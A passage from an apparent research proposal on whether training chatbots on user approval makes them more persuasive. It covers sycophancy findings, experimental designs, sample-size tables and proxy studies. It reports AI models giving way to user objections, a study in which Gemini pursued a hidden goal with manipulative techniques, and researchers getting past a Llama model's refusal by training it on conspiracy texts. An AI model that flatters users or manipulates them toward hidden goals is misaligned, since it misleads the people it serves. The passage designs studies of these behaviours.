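The agreement-neutral version is the hardest to build. Deleting examples that encourage agreement doesn't seem to work. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 such examples, using a method that reduces other unwanted behaviours, and it had little effect. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that agree with the user. In the earlier example of a mistaken claim, a half-point penalty would cancel the agreeing reply's lead, so the chatbot would keep agreeing 40% of the time however strongly developers trained it. With real replies, whose scores vary, the right penalty would depend on the strength of the training. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a reply that disagrees too softly to matter could go unpenalized.

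Researchers would have to check both whether a model shifts towards an answer that the prompt attributes to someone and whether it gives way when a user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Even the models fresh from pre-training shifted towards the attributed answer, and a professor's answer moved them more than an unreliable person's. But when a user objected without giving a reason, those models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave way more often. Giving way to objections matters more here, because a model arguing with the shopkeeper will hear them.

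The belief-trained version shows how much room there was for improvement. If it persuades no better than the chat-only version, we would learn little from a poor result for approval training, since even direct feedback on belief change didn't help. The belief-trained version would also get practice at arguing that the approval-trained version lacks. To find out whether the practice or the feedback made the difference, researchers could train a fifth version on people's ratings of the same persuasive conversations.

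The experimenters should also train each version several times, because two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. If persuasiveness varies across runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between one run of each version has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, however many people take part. Training four runs of each version would halve that error.

### Testing the versions on people who disagree

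Participants would first rate their support for positions on about ten issues, from 0 to 100. The researchers would then pick one position for each person to discuss, giving half the participants one they oppose. They would randomly assign each person to talk with one of the versions of the AI, which would be told to argue for the position, or to have a control conversation about something unrelated. Participants would rate the position again right after the conversation and a month later.

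When researchers choose people because they gave a low rating, those ratings may rise later even if the people hear no argument. Someone who puts her support for the drinks tax at 20 on a bad day, for example, may say 28 the next time. If the control group is chosen in the same way, its ratings will drift just as much, so the researchers can subtract that drift.

The researchers should separately analyse people who initially opposed the position being argued, because the average over everyone could hide that a version of the AI persuades sympathetic people well and opponents badly.

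The versions may also differ in how readily they follow the instruction. Dalmiere and colleagues found that their Llama model refused an instruction to be more persuasive even after it had been modified to refuse less. They got past this by training it on conspiracy texts, so all of their persuasion-trained versions began as conspiracy-trained ones. If approval training makes a model refuse more often, it will seem less persuasive for reasons largely unrelated to skill. The researchers should therefore report refusals separately but keep participants who encountered them in the main analysis, because dropping those participants would make the groups no longer comparable.

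### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that people's final views vary by σ points around what their starting views and their group would predict. With n people in each group, the gap between two groups' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Researchers usually call a gap significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push the result below the line half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gap δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

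n per group ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

The large studies of AI persuasion don't report σ directly. A value of 15 points is plausible but probably optimistic, since the uncertainty ranges that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 imply at least about 18. The power analysis in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) points to about 25. In a pilot, changes of view had a standard deviation of 1.43 on a five-point scale. If other information about participants explains half of that variance, the remaining standard deviation is about 25 points on a 100-point scale. That study's participants had economic misconceptions, and they may vary more than most people.

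| True gap between two versions | People per group, σ = 15 | σ = 18 | σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points, roughly the gap between the GPT-4o versions | 290 | 420 | 800 |
| 1.4 points, if 40% of that gap survives a month | 1,800 | 2,600 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 3,500 | 5,100 | 9,800 |
| 0.49 points, if 14% survives for 5 to 10 months | 14,700 | 21,200 | 40,900 |

Studies of the usual size can't detect most of these gaps. Frantzi and colleagues calculated that they needed about 70 people per group and recruited about 150, which was enough to show that talking to a model changed opinions. If σ is 18, an experiment with 150 people per group and one conversation each would reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more between versions.

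Testing the sceptical claim takes a slightly larger sample than testing the others. If the approval-trained and chat-only versions don't differ significantly, the sceptic may be right or the experiment may have been too small. To support the sceptic, the researchers would have to show that the gap is smaller than a limit they set in advance, such as 1 point. With a standard deviation of 18 and a true gap of zero, this takes about 5,550 people per group. One point is a reasonable limit because a smaller gap would matter little next to the 9.4 points the average conversation produced in the 2025 study.

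If half the participants begin opposed, each group of 5,550 would include 2,775 opponents, enough to detect a gap of about 1.35 points among them. If 31% of participants did not return after a month, as happened over a longer period in the 2026 follow-up, about 3,830 people per group would remain. That would be enough to detect a gap of 1.15 points, which is 40% of an initial gap of 2.9. I would not try to measure the gap after ten months, because detecting what remained would take several times as many people.

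### Why length and claims need their own condition

If the approval-trained version persuaded better, we would want to know whether it argued better or only wrote more, and so made more claims.

If approval training causes the model to make more claims, controlling for the number of claims removes part of the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure. Suppose the chat-only version makes three claims per conversation and moves people 9 points, while the approval-trained version makes nine claims and moves them 12 points. Approval training has then made the model 3 points more persuasive. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, the six extra claims account for 1.8 of those points, so controlling for claims would leave a difference of 1.2 points.

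The remaining 1.2 points may also be wrong. The chat-only version rarely makes nine claims unless the shopkeeper keeps asking for more, while the approval-trained version makes nine for almost anyone. If curious people are easier to persuade, the nine-claim conversations include the chat-only version's most receptive listeners but the approval-trained version's ordinary ones. Comparing those conversations would make approval training look less effective than it was, even though the researchers assigned people to versions at random.

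When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for claims in 2026, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was only about 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. They got better evidence by randomly assigning limits on how much and how fast the AI could write. The new experiment could do something similar by running every version with and without a length limit. The unlimited conversations would show the full effect of the training, and the limited ones would show how much of that effect remains when no version can write more than another.

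An instruction alone won't enforce the limit. In the 2026 experiment, some models consistently wrote more than the researchers asked for and others less, so the researchers reset each model's target every day. If the goal is an average of 54 words, and a model has averaged 64 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is

(54 − 0.4 × 64)/0.6 ≈ 47 words

This makes the versions' average lengths match, though individual messages can still differ.

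Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal number of claims either. The 2026 limit cut the AI's words per conversation by about five-sixths but its claims by only two-thirds, from roughly 37 to 12, so the shorter messages held nearly twice as many claims per word. Researchers with the resources for another condition might give every version the same list of facts about an issue and tell it to use no others. Any remaining gap would come from how the versions chose, ordered and explained those facts.

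Testing four versions, each with and without the length limit, requires eight groups. With 5,550 people in each group, the experiment would need 44,400 conversations plus the control group, fewer than in the 2025 study. Paying participants £12 an hour for 15-minute sessions would cost about £133,000, excluding the control group, the follow-up and the conversations needed to train the versions.

### Leaving out the instruction to persuade

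A second comparison would use the same four versions without telling them to argue for anything. Participants would ask their own questions about an issue, as the shopkeeper might ask what the drinks tax would do to her sales. Because no version has an assigned side, the researchers would measure movement relative to each person's starting view. Someone who goes from 30 to 35 and someone who goes from 70 to 65 have both moved 5 points towards the other side. Movement in the opposite direction would count as reinforcement of the starting view. A control group would again show how much people drift towards the middle anyway.

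*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) already used part of this design. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another it had only the goal. After the conversation, participants decided whether to commit real money, a measure the new experiment could copy. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting techniques in transcripts can't replace asking people what they believe.

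The model had a goal in both conditions, so the study measured how it pursued a goal, not whether it would start persuading people on its own. To test that, the drinks-tax conversations would need a condition in which the model has no goal.

The effects there will probably be small. If two versions differed by half a point, researchers would need about 20,000 people per group to detect it, assuming a standard deviation of 18. Starting with transcripts would be cheaper, because a few hundred would show how often each version takes the user's side, raises facts against it or gives way when the user objects. If the approval-trained version contradicts people much less often than the chat-only version, it is probably less likely to try to persuade opponents.

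### What each result would mean

The table shows how the main results would bear on three claims. The strong claim is that approval training is enough to make a model persuasive, the middle claim is that it builds some useful skill, and the sceptical claim is that it teaches only how to please. The results cover only people who began opposed and talked to versions of the model instructed to persuade.

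| Result | Strong claim | Middle claim | Sceptical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-trained beats chat-only by 3 points or more and matches belief-trained | Supports | Supports, but the gain is larger than expected | Refutes |
| Approval-trained beats chat-only by 1 to 3 points, and belief-trained does better still | Counts against | Supports | Counts against |
| Approval-trained is within 1 point of chat-only, and belief-trained is well ahead | Refutes | Counts against | Supports |
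| Approval-trained is no better than chat-only, but agreement-neutral is ahead | Refutes | Partly supports, since giving way hides a real gain | Counts against |
| Approval-trained is ahead only when there is no length limit | Counts against | Partly supports, since the gain comes from writing more | Partly supports |
| No version beats chat-only | Counts against | Leaves open | Leaves open |

The limits of 1 and 3 points are judgements, and the researchers should fix them before collecting data. Otherwise, a supporter of the middle claim could count almost any small gain as success.

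The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, since Dalmiere and colleagues found no detectable gain from their final stage of training on belief change. It would suggest that the chat-only version already had most of the persuasive skill it could use.

### Weaker evidence that could come sooner

Researchers could start with open models whose developers have published versions from before and after preference training. Yao and colleagues used several, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Testing one model's persuasiveness before and after that training would take about 10,000 conversations to detect a 1-point gap. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would make a useful pair because Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than doubled how often OLMo 3 gave in to users but slightly reduced it in Tülu 3. If both became more persuasive, a greater tendency to agree couldn't be the only reason.

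This test is limited because these models' preference training contains few judgements by ordinary users. In about half of OLMo 3's preference examples, the larger model's reply was assumed to be better, and GPT-4.1 picked the better reply in most of the rest. We would therefore learn more about preference training in general than about approval from people. The models are also small, at about seven or eight billion parameters.

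Researchers could also test pairs of models that differ in one trait people may like, such as warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models with copies trained to be warmer. The warm copies' error rates were 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11.0 points higher when the user's message included a belief. Telling both versions to argue for the drinks tax would test whether a warmer manner persuades people, though a developer can train warmth without using ratings.

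Testing every release of one product would also help. If researchers had given each release of GPT-4o the same persuasion test, they could have seen whether persuasiveness rose steadily or jumped at particular updates. About 420 people per release would be enough to detect another gap of 3.5 points. Researchers would have to test each version before the company retired it, and they would still have to guess what had changed in training.

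The easiest substitute would be to check whether models that users rank higher, for example on LM Arena, also score higher in tests of persuasion. But the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested only seven models with their developers' own post-training, which is too few to say much. With seven models, researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of almost 0.9 or higher, and detecting one of 0.5 would take about 29 models. Even a strong correlation could have nothing to do with training on approval, because larger models may both rank higher and know more, which could make them more persuasive.

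Only developers can run the closest version of the four-way experiment on the chatbots most people use. They have the copies from before and after each stage of training, and they know which stages used ratings. Some can also test persuasion on people. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran a study that supplied results for the public documentation of Gemini 3. Google could run the same test on copies from before and after training on people's preferences, and OpenAI could retrain a model without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and compare it with the original. Either company could publish how much each copy changed people's beliefs without releasing the models or the users' data.
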